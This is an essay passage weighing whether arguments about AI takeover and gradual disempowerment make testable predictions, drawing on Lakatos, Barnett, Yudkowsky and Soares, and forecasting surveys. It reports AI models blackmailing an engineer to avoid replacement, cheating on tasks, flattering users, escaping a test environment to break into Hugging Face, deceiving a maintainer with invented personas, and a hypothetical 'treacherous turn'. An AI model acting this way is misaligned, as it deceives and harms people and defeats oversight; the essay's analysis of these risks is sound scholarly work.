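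They also needed to settle what counts as a new prediction. Walt applied his idea to the Cold War, when many countries allied with the United States even though its coalition was already far stronger than the Soviet one. If he developed the idea from the Middle Eastern cases alone, the Cold War alliances count as a novel fact in Zahar's sense, because he did not need them to build it. They are not novel in Lakatos's original sense, because people already knew about them.

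Waltz's preference for explanation is harder to accept, because a flexible theory can explain almost any outcome once the outcome is known. That is the fault Vasquez was complaining about. Waltz nevertheless thought Lakatos was on his side. E-International Relations, a website on world politics, quotes him praising Lakatos for demolishing the notion that scholars can test theories simply by comparing them with facts.

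Neither of these verdicts ended the argument. Scholars of international relations published a book on progress in their field in 2003, and according to Abe, Vasquez himself recommended there that they appraise theories in more than one way. Burawoy (2013), in *Marxism after Polanyi*, conceded that mainstream social science had long since abandoned Marxism, but he went on developing it. The two sides came closest to agreement on particular predictions, though they still disagreed about what a failed prediction implied for the whole tradition. The Elmans granted that Schroeder's evidence posed a problem for Waltz's theory, and Burawoy did not deny that Marx's prediction of capitalism's collapse had failed.

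### Who decides what belongs to the programme?

Critics of gradual disempowerment will face the same difficulty with grouping. The core proposed earlier is one possible reconstruction, and a different one could change the verdict.

If AI does most of the work in 2050 and its owners firmly control everyone else, Drago and Laine will have been right about who gains. But the programme will have failed if its core includes the claim that power passes from owners to the AI systems themselves, which Kulveit and colleagues consider possible. If that claim belongs to the protective belt, only one version of the programme will have failed. A critic could also widen the programme to include Kasirzadeh's account, in which many smaller disruptions lead to a collapse. A chain of cyberattacks and market crashes would then count as a success for theories that had not predicted it.

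A critic can deal with part of this problem by trying several reconstructions of the core and reporting whether the verdict changes. If gradual disempowerment is degenerating on every reasonable version, it matters little who defined the core. If the verdict changes, the critic should judge each version separately and not the programme as a whole. Supporters could help by publishing their own core before the results come in. But Lakatos did not expect a new programme to have one ready because, as Burawoy points out, he thought that a hard core develops slowly, through a long period of trial and error.

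### How long is long enough?

Vasquez recommended judging a programme only after many scholars have worked on it for a long time. Waltz's book was 18 years old when Vasquez judged its programme, and Marxism was more than a century old when Lakatos condemned it. Gradual disempowerment theories are much younger than either was, so their lack of confirmed novel predictions is still only weak evidence against them.

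Even a young theory should make predictions, however. Confirmation can take decades, but a theorist can write down a dated forecast quickly. Critics could check Trotsky's forecast in 1917 because he had published it in 1906.

Supporters also have to be consistent about the programme's age. If they date it from Bostrom's 2002 paper or Christiano's 2019 post, it is 24 or 7 years old, and they cannot ask for the patience due to a new programme. It is most reasonable to treat those older works as the preliminary period that Lakatos described and to date the programme from January 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues set out the dependence claim in full.

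Lakatos allowed physicists decades of leniency, but that would not help some supporters of gradual disempowerment theories, because their forecasts can be checked sooner. Mowshowitz's forecast, for example, will have failed if humanity has not passed his point of no return by the late 2030s.

### Warnings that change what people do

An economist who announces that a sound bank is about to fail may cause it to fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička uses this example from the sociologist Robert Merton to argue that people's response to AI will depend on how they interpret it as well as on what it does. He defines a "social singularity" as a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists.

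A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If the bank's owners hear it and put in more capital, the bank survives and the economist appears to have been wrong. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to act on their paper, so if the warning works, their forecast could appear to have failed. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could also help make itself true by discouraging people from training for occupations that still need them.

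The difficulty comes from forecasts that leave the response out. Let *L* be a large loss of human influence and *A* be effective action by governments. Then

*P*(*L*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*L* | *A*) + *P*(not *A*) × *P*(*L* | not *A*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a large loss is 0.8 if governments do nothing and 0.2 if they act. Before anyone warns them, the chance that they will act is 0.1, so the overall chance of a large loss is 0.74. A persuasive warning raises the chance of action to 0.7, which lowers the overall chance of a large loss to 0.38. The two conditional probabilities and the theorist's understanding of how institutions work have not changed.

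The remedy is to forecast those two quantities separately, by saying what will happen if governments adopt a named policy and if they do not. Trotsky did this in 1936, when he wrote that if the Soviet dictatorship fell and no new socialist government replaced it, capitalism would return and industry would decline catastrophically. Burawoy quoted the passage in 1990, a year before the Soviet Union collapsed. Capitalism did return, and Russian industrial output fell steeply over the next few years.

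Supporters of gradual disempowerment could make a similar pair of forecasts about democracies that come to depend on AI companies for most of their revenue. They could predict that governments will keep adopting most of the policies that majorities favour where citizens can overturn laws by binding referendum, but will adopt markedly fewer within fifteen years where citizens cannot. If both groups of countries stayed equally responsive, supporters could not say that the warning had prevented the decline, because the countries without binding referendums had not acted on it.

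Without a comparison of this kind, "our warning worked" is an ad hoc adjustment. It would also conflict with the view of Kulveit and colleagues that most legal limits on AI will be stopgaps. If a few ordinary laws turned out to be enough, Kulveit and colleagues would have underestimated resistance.

Marxists could have used a similar defence. They could have said that employers and governments granted higher wages and pensions because they feared a revolution, so the prediction of growing poverty was self-defeating. This explanation implies that workers would lose ground once the fear had faded, for instance after the Soviet Union collapsed. Publishing that implication in 1980 would have been a risky conditional forecast, but a Marxist who thought of it only after inequality had risen was accommodating a known fact.

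Conditional forecasts solve only part of the problem, because governments do not adopt policies at random. Countries that give their citizens binding referendums probably had more responsive governments to begin with, so a difference between them and other countries might have nothing to do with the referendums. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing each country with its own past and by comparing similar countries that acted at different times. They also need some countries that do not act. If every major government adopted the same protection at once, people might keep their influence without ever learning whether they would have lost it otherwise.

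## Do arguments for existential risk from AI predict anything before the catastrophe?

Researchers can check a forecast about taxes or referendums while people are still in control. The best-known warnings about AI concern a sudden takeover, which might leave nobody to check whether the warnings were right. Matthew Barnett has argued since 2024 that the people who give these warnings predict almost nothing that others could check before a takeover.

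### The charge

Barnett first criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that wants to stop the development of more powerful AI. Several people there seemed to think that AI was more than 80 per cent likely to wipe out humanity this century unless the world paused. Barnett, who put the figure below 20 per cent, argued that anyone whose model of the world justified such high confidence should be able to use it to predict something new before the catastrophe. He knew of no major prediction MIRI had made in twenty years that had come true.

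Barnett and colleagues made the case at length in November 2025, in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. That is a reason to check their account of the book, but it has no bearing on whether the book's theory makes predictions. Their charge has three parts:

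1. The theory is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and makes no testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first.
2. When those systems behave in ways that seem to contradict the theory, its supporters say that it was compatible with the evidence all along.
3. The theory therefore only explains facts after people know them.

Lakatos made nearly the same complaint about Marxism. The third part is also easy to test, because one clear prediction that came true would refute it.

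Yudkowsky and Soares base their theory on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, but it left them with a taste for ice cream, which would have been hard to foresee. They argue that training an AI to be helpful would similarly leave it with aims that only partly overlap with helpfulness. Once it was powerful enough, it would pursue those aims and kill everyone as a side effect.

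Barnett and colleagues think training is more like upbringing than natural selection. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what a person learns in a lifetime, while training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial neural network. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, today's AI systems should quite often do things their developers trained them not to do, especially in unfamiliar situations, whereas if Barnett and colleagues are right, behaviour should follow training closely. So the theory does imply something about weaker systems, and the first part of the charge is too strong. The remaining question is whether anyone published such predictions before the evidence came in.

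### Can an endpoint be easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky answers complaints like Barnett's by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, explains this with the chess comparison that a defender of gradual disempowerment also used. It is easier to predict that the program Stockfish will win than to predict which moves it will make. A smarter AI would likewise be harder to predict step by step and more certain to get what it wanted.

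Barnett accepts that this is sometimes true but doubts that chess is a good comparison. A chess game has two players, fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning. Nobody has shown that humanity and AI will face each other as two players, or that the AI will want to win. Winning might also mean owning more than people do rather than killing them.

Other examples support Yudkowsky's principle but also show its limits. Take a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. The chance that it has decayed after *t* minutes is

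*P*(*t*) = 1 − 2⁻ᵗ

An atom with a half-life of one minute is almost certain to decay within an hour, though no physicist can say exactly when. The chance that it survives that long is about one in a billion billion. The same formula also gives the probability that it will have decayed by any earlier moment, which is 50 per cent after one minute, 75 per cent after two and 97 per cent after five. Anyone with a large number of such atoms could check those figures in minutes.

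Climate scientists can likewise estimate the average temperature in 2100 although they cannot forecast the weather two months ahead. But their models also give estimates for 2040 and 2070, and a model that gave one only for 2100 would deserve suspicion. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky on the nights before the impact, even if they don't know its colour. Even in the chess game, a second program would usually rate the beginner's position as worse and worse well before checkmate.

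A correct theory of an endpoint therefore need not predict every step, but it nearly always implies some facts along the way. Leonardo da Vinci's reasoning about flight is an exception. He saw that birds could fly and inferred that people might one day do so too, but he could not predict any stage in the development of aircraft. His reasoning showed only that human flight was possible. Barnett accepts the equivalent claims about AI, that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He objects to inferring a probability above 80 per cent from those claims, which da Vinci's kind of argument cannot justify.

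### Were the warning signs predicted?

In an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares support their theory with cases from current AI that they think look just as it predicts. In a test that Anthropic staged in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails in which an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair. Another Claude model regularly cheated on programming tasks. After an update, ChatGPT agreed with users and flattered them whatever they said.

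Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that the AI systems learned from human writing. They conclude that the evidence fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of "alien drives".

Both sides are partly right. An AI with alien aims is roughly as likely to blackmail people as one with human aims, so blackmail doesn't help us decide between those two theories. Blackmail is less likely if developers can easily make AI nice, and Yudkowsky and Soares present their list mainly as evidence against that third view. But Barnett and colleagues offered the "human drives" theory to explain a list they had already seen, which is accommodation by their own standard.

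In a line-by-line reply to the essay, S.K. offers a better candidate for an alien drive. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Few people would do that, but no one had predicted the obsession with spirals. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the dispute doesn't matter, because a superintelligent being with ordinary human selfishness would also be dangerous.

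Predictions written before these systems existed are a more useful test. In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Christiano's 2019 warning about machine learning that optimises measurable goals fits cases where these systems cheat on tasks. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, warned that training on human approval could produce "sycophants", AI systems that seek approval by any means.

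These statements refute the third part of the charge as Barnett and colleagues word it, if that part is meant to cover arguments for AI risk in general. But the predictions were not very risky, because none included how often the behaviour would occur or how capable an AI would have to be before it began. A decade without such behaviour would not have refuted Omohundro, since he could have said that AI was still too weak.

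It is also unclear who should get credit for the successful predictions. Christiano and Cotra both considered catastrophe much less likely than Yudkowsky did. Counting their successes in favor of Yudkowsky's theory is the same mistake as crediting orthodox Marxists with Trotsky's forecast.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He took the arrival of human-level AI seriously when most experts ignored or ridiculed the idea. But he expected a small group to write a program that would improve itself, dismissed neural networks, and gave little weight to computing power. He was wrong on all three points about the systems that companies went on to build. He did better in a 2021 exchange with Christiano about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16 per cent, and Christiano gave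 it 8 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. That result should at least double an observer's odds on Yudkowsky's view of the pace of progress relative to Christiano's, but it is not evidence about what goals AI systems will have.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The evidence has grown since Yudkowsky and Soares drew up their list. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents METR studied plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

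METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). In one case, an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase the evidence (Futurism, *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, 2026).

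In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. The models spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the problem they were working on, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that an agent had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to try to persuade one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The institute described its conduct as a kind of deception that "until recently, had been largely theoretical".

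Theorists had therefore described this behaviour before anyone saw it clearly outside a laboratory, which counts in their favour. Omohundro's sentence about breaking into other machines looks especially accurate. But the agents were taking tests of hacking skill, and the British researchers had switched off some safety filters. OpenAI's models were pursuing a test answer, not their own survival or more power. *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, in The Decoder, reports a separate experiment by the laboratory Palisade Research, in which the success rate for self-copying between weakly defended computers rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year. Those agents were following instructions, so the result shows their ability to copy themselves, not an inclination to do so.

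The incidents also fit the rival view. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues named cheating of this kind among the most plausible future risks, because existing systems were already doing it. They dispute only that it will kill everyone. The findings of 2026 are strong evidence against the view that AI would be easy to control, but much weaker evidence against the view that its failures will be serious but correctable.

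Warnings about AI may help to cause the behaviour they predict, because language models learn from text that includes decades of fiction and essays about machines that resist their makers. A model that blackmails an engineer in a test to avoid being replaced may be imitating those texts. Developers could investigate this by removing such texts from a model's training data and repeating the test.

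### Does good behaviour count against the theory?

Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its developers never foresaw, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues think this is strong evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, writing that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its aims, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker's home-made cookies are part of a plot to poison the office, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

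S.K. replies that no known AI could yet survive without people or take over, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now. This idea predates ChatGPT's friendly behaviour, so it is not an ad hoc rescue. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. But the idea makes the theory harder to test, because friendly behaviour fits both a friendly AI and a hostile one that is waiting until it can win.

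It can be legitimate to cite an AI's bad behaviour as evidence of harmful aims while dismissing its good behaviour as uninformative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with harmful aims misbehaves in 1 test out of 100 and an AI without them in 1 out of 10,000. A single bad result multiplies the odds of harmful aims by 100, while a single good result multiplies them by 0.99, so one act of blackmail can outweigh many pleasant conversations.

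But a thousand good results in a row would divide the odds by about 20,000, if each test were independent of the others. The two sides disagree about whether the tests are independent. If an AI behaves well because it recognises that it is in a test, or knows that it could not get away with anything, a thousand good results provide little more information than one. S.K. thinks that current systems are probably aware when people are testing them. Supporters could turn this into a prediction, for example that AI systems will misbehave more often when they have good reason to believe that nobody is watching. If systems misbehaved equally often whether or not they had reason to believe this, even as they became more capable, the idea that they are hostile and waiting for an opportunity would lose support.

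Barnett and colleagues predict instead that developers will keep making AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them. They say this has worked from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from weak systems may not hold the first time an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, when nobody gets a second try. Barnett and colleagues doubt there is a sharp line between weak systems and ones that strong. Their example is Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not conquer the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range.

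Some evidence from 2026 favours the view that trial and error will correct AI models' behaviour. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation, after a misconfiguration gave it access to the internet. The oldest of the three models recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. A newer one also recognised this, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The newest model behaved best, as this view predicts, but three cases are too few to establish a trend.

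Critics of the takeover argument also contradict one another. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, published in the same month as the Mechanize essay, El Louadi (2025) argued that the evidence had already refuted every link in the argument. He wrote that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment in AI. If he is right that such observations matter, the argument is testable, and Barnett and colleagues are wrong to call it unfalsifiable. Testing can also go against a critic, as when the British institute reported within nine months that agents had deceived people to reach a goal, although nobody has observed lethal misalignment.

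If ChatGPT made supporters of the arguments for existential risk from AI more worried, a different result should have made them less worried. The same applies to signs of gradual disempowerment.

### Sceptics and worried experts look for a test

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, released by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to find out what evidence would bring together the views of people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk. The institute recruited eleven people from each side. The worried participants were specialists. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, and two were specialists. Open Philanthropy paid for the project and suggested many of the worried participants.

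For eight weeks, the sceptics and the worried participants read, debated online and discussed their differences in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 moved from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to pay attention to AI.

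The main task was to find "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's estimates the most. A good crux needs an uncertain answer that makes a real difference. Imagine a worried participant who starts at 25 per cent and thinks some event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will drop to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7 per cent. The weighted average is still 25 per cent:

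0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

At least half of the worried participants had a question that gave them about 5 per cent or more as much information as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would occur, though 5 per cent is a small share.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions and collected forecasts on the most promising. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent.

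The individual forecasts are more informative. The table gives the median answers from 2023 and how likely the sceptics thought a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group's probability | Sceptics' probability | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 1% | 1% |
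| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI of their own after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Peer-reviewed studies in four fields show AI adopting subgoals such as self-preservation | 65% | 14% | 0.15% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The worried group made distinctive predictions about the years before a catastrophe, with probabilities and a deadline. If the first event occurs, an undecided observer should multiply the odds that the worried group's outlook is right by 25. If it has not occurred by 2031, those odds should fall by about a quarter. So the first part of the charge is wrong about these eleven people, though it may be right about Yudkowsky and Soares.

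But even if the two groups agreed on the event, they would still disagree about the catastrophe. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate tenfold, but only to 1 per cent. Both groups already thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They differed over whether AI would develop goals that led to human extinction, whether society would respond well, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Short-term events reveal little about the last of these. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

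The first question in the table is still open. METR's 2026 findings partly support a "yes", an outcome to which the sceptics had given a 1% chance. But METR, quoted in Futurism, also judged that the agents of early 2026 could not have kept a large rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected them to become substantially better at this in the following months.

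### What forecasters have learned since

Some results are now available from a larger tournament that the same institute held in 2022 with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the actual results, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

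The data do not show that the more worried specialists also deserve more trust about extinction. Participants who made accurate short-term forecasts were no more and no less worried about long-term risks than the others. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. With only 38 of 172 questions settled, the institute regards short-term accuracy as limited evidence about whose long-term view to believe.

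Sceptical forecasters now expect AI to matter more than they did. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

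In a later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Experts who think this way treat the speed of progress as evidence, so events before 2030 can change their forecast. The survey closed in June, before the Hugging Face break-in became public.

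### Which parts of the charge apply to gradual disempowerment?

Supporters of the gradual disempowerment theory cannot use Yudkowsky's defence, because their theory is about how the catastrophe comes about. Someone who predicts a takeover can be right about it even if they are wrong about everything that happens first. But if AI did most of the work for decades and institutions still served people as well as before, the dependence claim would be wrong, even if some AI later seized power.

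The first part of Barnett's charge therefore applies only in a weaker form. Supporters do forecast events before the endpoint, but most of their forecasts lack dates and thresholds, and many of the events are also consistent with rival theories. The second part applies more fully, because supporters can say "institutions still need people" much as takeover theorists can say "AI is still too weak to rebel", and either claim can postpone a test indefinitely. The gradual version is still easier to test, because one occupation or country can stop needing people years before the rest of the world does, and researchers can observe what happens there. Takeover theorists have no equally safe way to observe a small-scale case of an AI that is strong enough to win.

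The adversarial collaboration included one question that comes close to gradual disempowerment. Participants forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the question left unclear whether a world in which people follow AI advisers that faithfully serve their interests would count as displacement. Supporters of gradual disempowerment would need to settle that before they could score either forecast.

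The 2026 survey has a nearer deadline, 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by then. Forecasters who expected more such cases mostly cited better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Those tools could also help a ruler who still depends on citizens' taxes, so the collapse of two democracies would not by itself support the dependence claim. It would support the claim if democracy failed mainly where governments had come to rely least on their citizens' work and taxes.

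## How much does it count against a warning that it cannot yet be tested?

Suppose Barnett is right that nobody can check the theory of AI takeover before a takeover happens. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses the danger for this reason. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into premises. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and that warnings about AI are contradictory because they describe a machine able to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it. He concludes that the warnings are unfounded speculation. Even if all his premises are true, that conclusion is about the quality of the arguments. The danger could still be real, just as a bridge may be about to collapse even if the person who says so is only guessing.

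### Kinds of untestability

Some claims are untestable in principle because no possible observation could conflict with them. One example is the claim that people have already lost their influence in a way no measurement could ever detect. Such a claim also gives nobody a reason to act, since life would look the same whether it was true or false.

Other claims cannot be tested with present means but may become testable later. In 1700 nobody could have checked whether people would one day harness nuclear energy. Some true claims may even become untestable. Cosmologists expect distant galaxies to have faded from view in about 100 billion years. Astronomers living then would see only their own galaxy and could not confirm that billions of others exist.

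A third group consists of claims that only the catastrophe would fully test. For example, directly testing the claim that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone would require building one.

The computer scientist Vojtech Kovarik looked for true theories that would have seemed both false and untestable in slightly different circumstances. His best example was Newton's theory of gravity, as it would seem to people who had spent their whole lives in an underground bunker. They would see objects fall and conclude that things fall down. Newton's claim that all objects attract one another would seem stranger and more complicated to them, and nothing in the bunker would seem to support it.

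A reader objected that these people could carry out the Cavendish experiment. In 1798 the English scientist Henry Cavendish hung small lead balls from a wire and measured how far large ones pulled them aside. The force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a very small constant. If a 150 kg ball and a 1 kg ball have their centres 25 cm apart, the pull between them is about 60 million times weaker than the small ball's weight. Nobody would notice it by accident, but someone who had Newton's theory would know what to look for. Kovarik accepted that this partly spoiled his example. It also shows that a claim may seem untestable because nobody has tried hard enough to think of a test.

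The Cavendish experiment works because gravity follows the same law for lead balls as for planets. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst behaviour only from AI strong enough to win, so experiments on weak systems may miss it. Another of Kovarik's examples is closer to the AI case. Before large amounts of sugar were available, people ate sweet things mostly as fruit, and nothing in their experience showed that a lot of sugar is unhealthy. Doctors could have found out by extracting sugar and feeding it to a few volunteers. A trial of superintelligence could not be limited to a few volunteers, because it could endanger everyone.

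Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask whether theorists could study the danger with models. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and take no position on whether it is true. They compare the problem to an argument about whether a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will reach it. If a critic says the rocket will miss because the Moon will move, a model with a stationary Moon cannot settle the argument.

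By the same reasoning, a useful model of AI must include whatever the argument for extinction relies on. The AI must be able to take apart almost anything in its world, humanity must be able to die out, and the AI must have some way around its restrictions, such as copying itself. The model must not include actions labelled "help" and "harm". For a rigorous result, experts must also be able to find the AI's best strategy and prove that it is the best. Simple games usually meet this last requirement but lack the other features, and realistic simulations are too complicated to solve.

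Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real. This doesn't support the warning, but it does mean that an AI's harmless behaviour in a simple game is little reassurance, just as a model with a stationary Moon is little help in predicting whether a rocket will reach it.

### Is the denial any easier to test?

If no observation can count for or against a warning, none can count for or against its denial either. So if being untestable were evidence that a claim is false, both the warning and its denial would become less likely, which is impossible because one of them must be true.

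The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a version of this argument in reply to Barnett. He said that falsifiability is a property of a pair of theories, not of one theory alone. On this view, calling a theory of doom unfalsifiable means that it makes the same predictions as some rival, so the rival is equally unfalsifiable. He thought that MIRI's theory and the more hopeful ones make the same predictions until it is nearly too late. He called this unfortunate for humanity but said it does not count against either theory.

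Another participant disagreed and compared the claim that Jesus will come again with the claim that he will not. Only the second is falsifiable on Popper's definition, because his return would disprove it, while the first sets no deadline after which it would be false. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who expects the return must give it some chance of happening tomorrow, so each day without it is slight evidence against their view.

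Popper's definition identifies theories that rule something out, while Kokotajlo's identifies evidence that should move a person from one theory to another, which matters more to someone deciding what to believe. His answer about the return of Jesus also depends on when the theory says the event could happen. If one theory gives an AI takeover a 2 per cent chance every year and its rival gives it none, twenty years without a takeover should lower the odds on the first theory by about a third. But if its supporters expect no takeover until AI reaches some unspecified level of ability, they can regard all twenty years as irrelevant.

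The symmetry also does not make a warning and its denial equally likely. Kokotajlo accepts that a sceptic may start with a low probability of doom, or defer to experts who do, and then see no reason to change that estimate. He only asks sceptics to give that as their reason instead of citing unfalsifiability.

He thinks the word is more useful for judging people, since fortune-tellers and pundits often avoid any prediction that their audience would not already make. He rated MIRI above the average intellectual in this respect but below some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo regards those views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. A person can evidently believe in a terrible endpoint and still make forecasts that others can check.

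### Growing more certain

People who defend a warning by saying it cannot be tested often also say that recent events have made them more worried. One participant in the same debate pointed out that the success of language models could raise their confidence only if failure would have lowered it, so the theory was testable all along. Under the same rule, called conservation of expected evidence, supporters of gradual disempowerment cannot count a lack of warning signs as support.

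The rule also limits how far confidence can rise. Let *T* be the theory and *E* the evidence. *T* and *E* cannot both be true more often than *T* is, so

*P*(*T* | *E*) ≤ *P*(*T*) / *P*(*E*)

Suppose someone gives the theory a 50 per cent probability and is 90 per cent sure that language models will succeed. The models' success can then raise the theory's probability to at most 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent. Success could raise it to 80 per cent only if this person had given success a chance of 62.5 per cent or less. If they had given success a 40 per cent chance, and it raised the theory's probability to 80 per cent, failure should have lowered that probability to 30 per cent. A supporter who says "this is just what we expected" and also reports a large increase in confidence is therefore making a mistake.

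One defender of theoretical reasoning replied that a mathematician can learn something overnight without observing anything. This is true, and people can become more worried by noticing a consequence of what they already believed. But they must also have been open to finding reasons to worry less. If a successful proof that AI goals tend to go wrong would raise their confidence, repeated failures to find one should lower it.

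Another participant had become more worried partly because other researchers' plans for controlling AI had visible flaws and his own attempts had failed too. He therefore predicted that there would still be no clear theory of how to align AI. A successful theory would count against his view, but the continued lack of one would be only weak evidence for it, because someone who thinks engineers will make AI safe by trial and error, without any deep theory, would predict the same thing.

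The rule also applies to critics. Barnett and colleagues cannot consistently call the takeover theory unfalsifiable and count the good behaviour of today's AI as strong evidence against it. If that behaviour is evidence, the theory is testable, and their real complaint is that its supporters will not accept the result.

### Why the most feared risks are the hardest to study

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. This pattern might be a reason to doubt their warnings, even when the warnings cannot yet be tested. Climate researchers have models with some record of success and evidence from past changes in temperature. Researchers who study misaligned AI have mostly analogies, abstract arguments, and observations of systems that may be very unlike future ones.

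Garfinkel suggests that a reasonable person who first hears of such a danger might give it about a 10 per cent chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Studying it properly would have about a 90 per cent chance of making that person less worried. Dangers that nobody can study properly stay near 10 per cent, so they come to rank among the most worrying, perhaps only because the evidence that would have lowered their ranking is missing.

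Garfinkel thinks it can be rational to worry while expecting that clarity would probably be reassuring, because it might instead be alarming. But he thinks the lack of clarity gives people's starting points a large influence. Some ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as if a high probability were the default until evidence lowered it. Garfinkel starts with a low probability and expects arguments to justify raising it.

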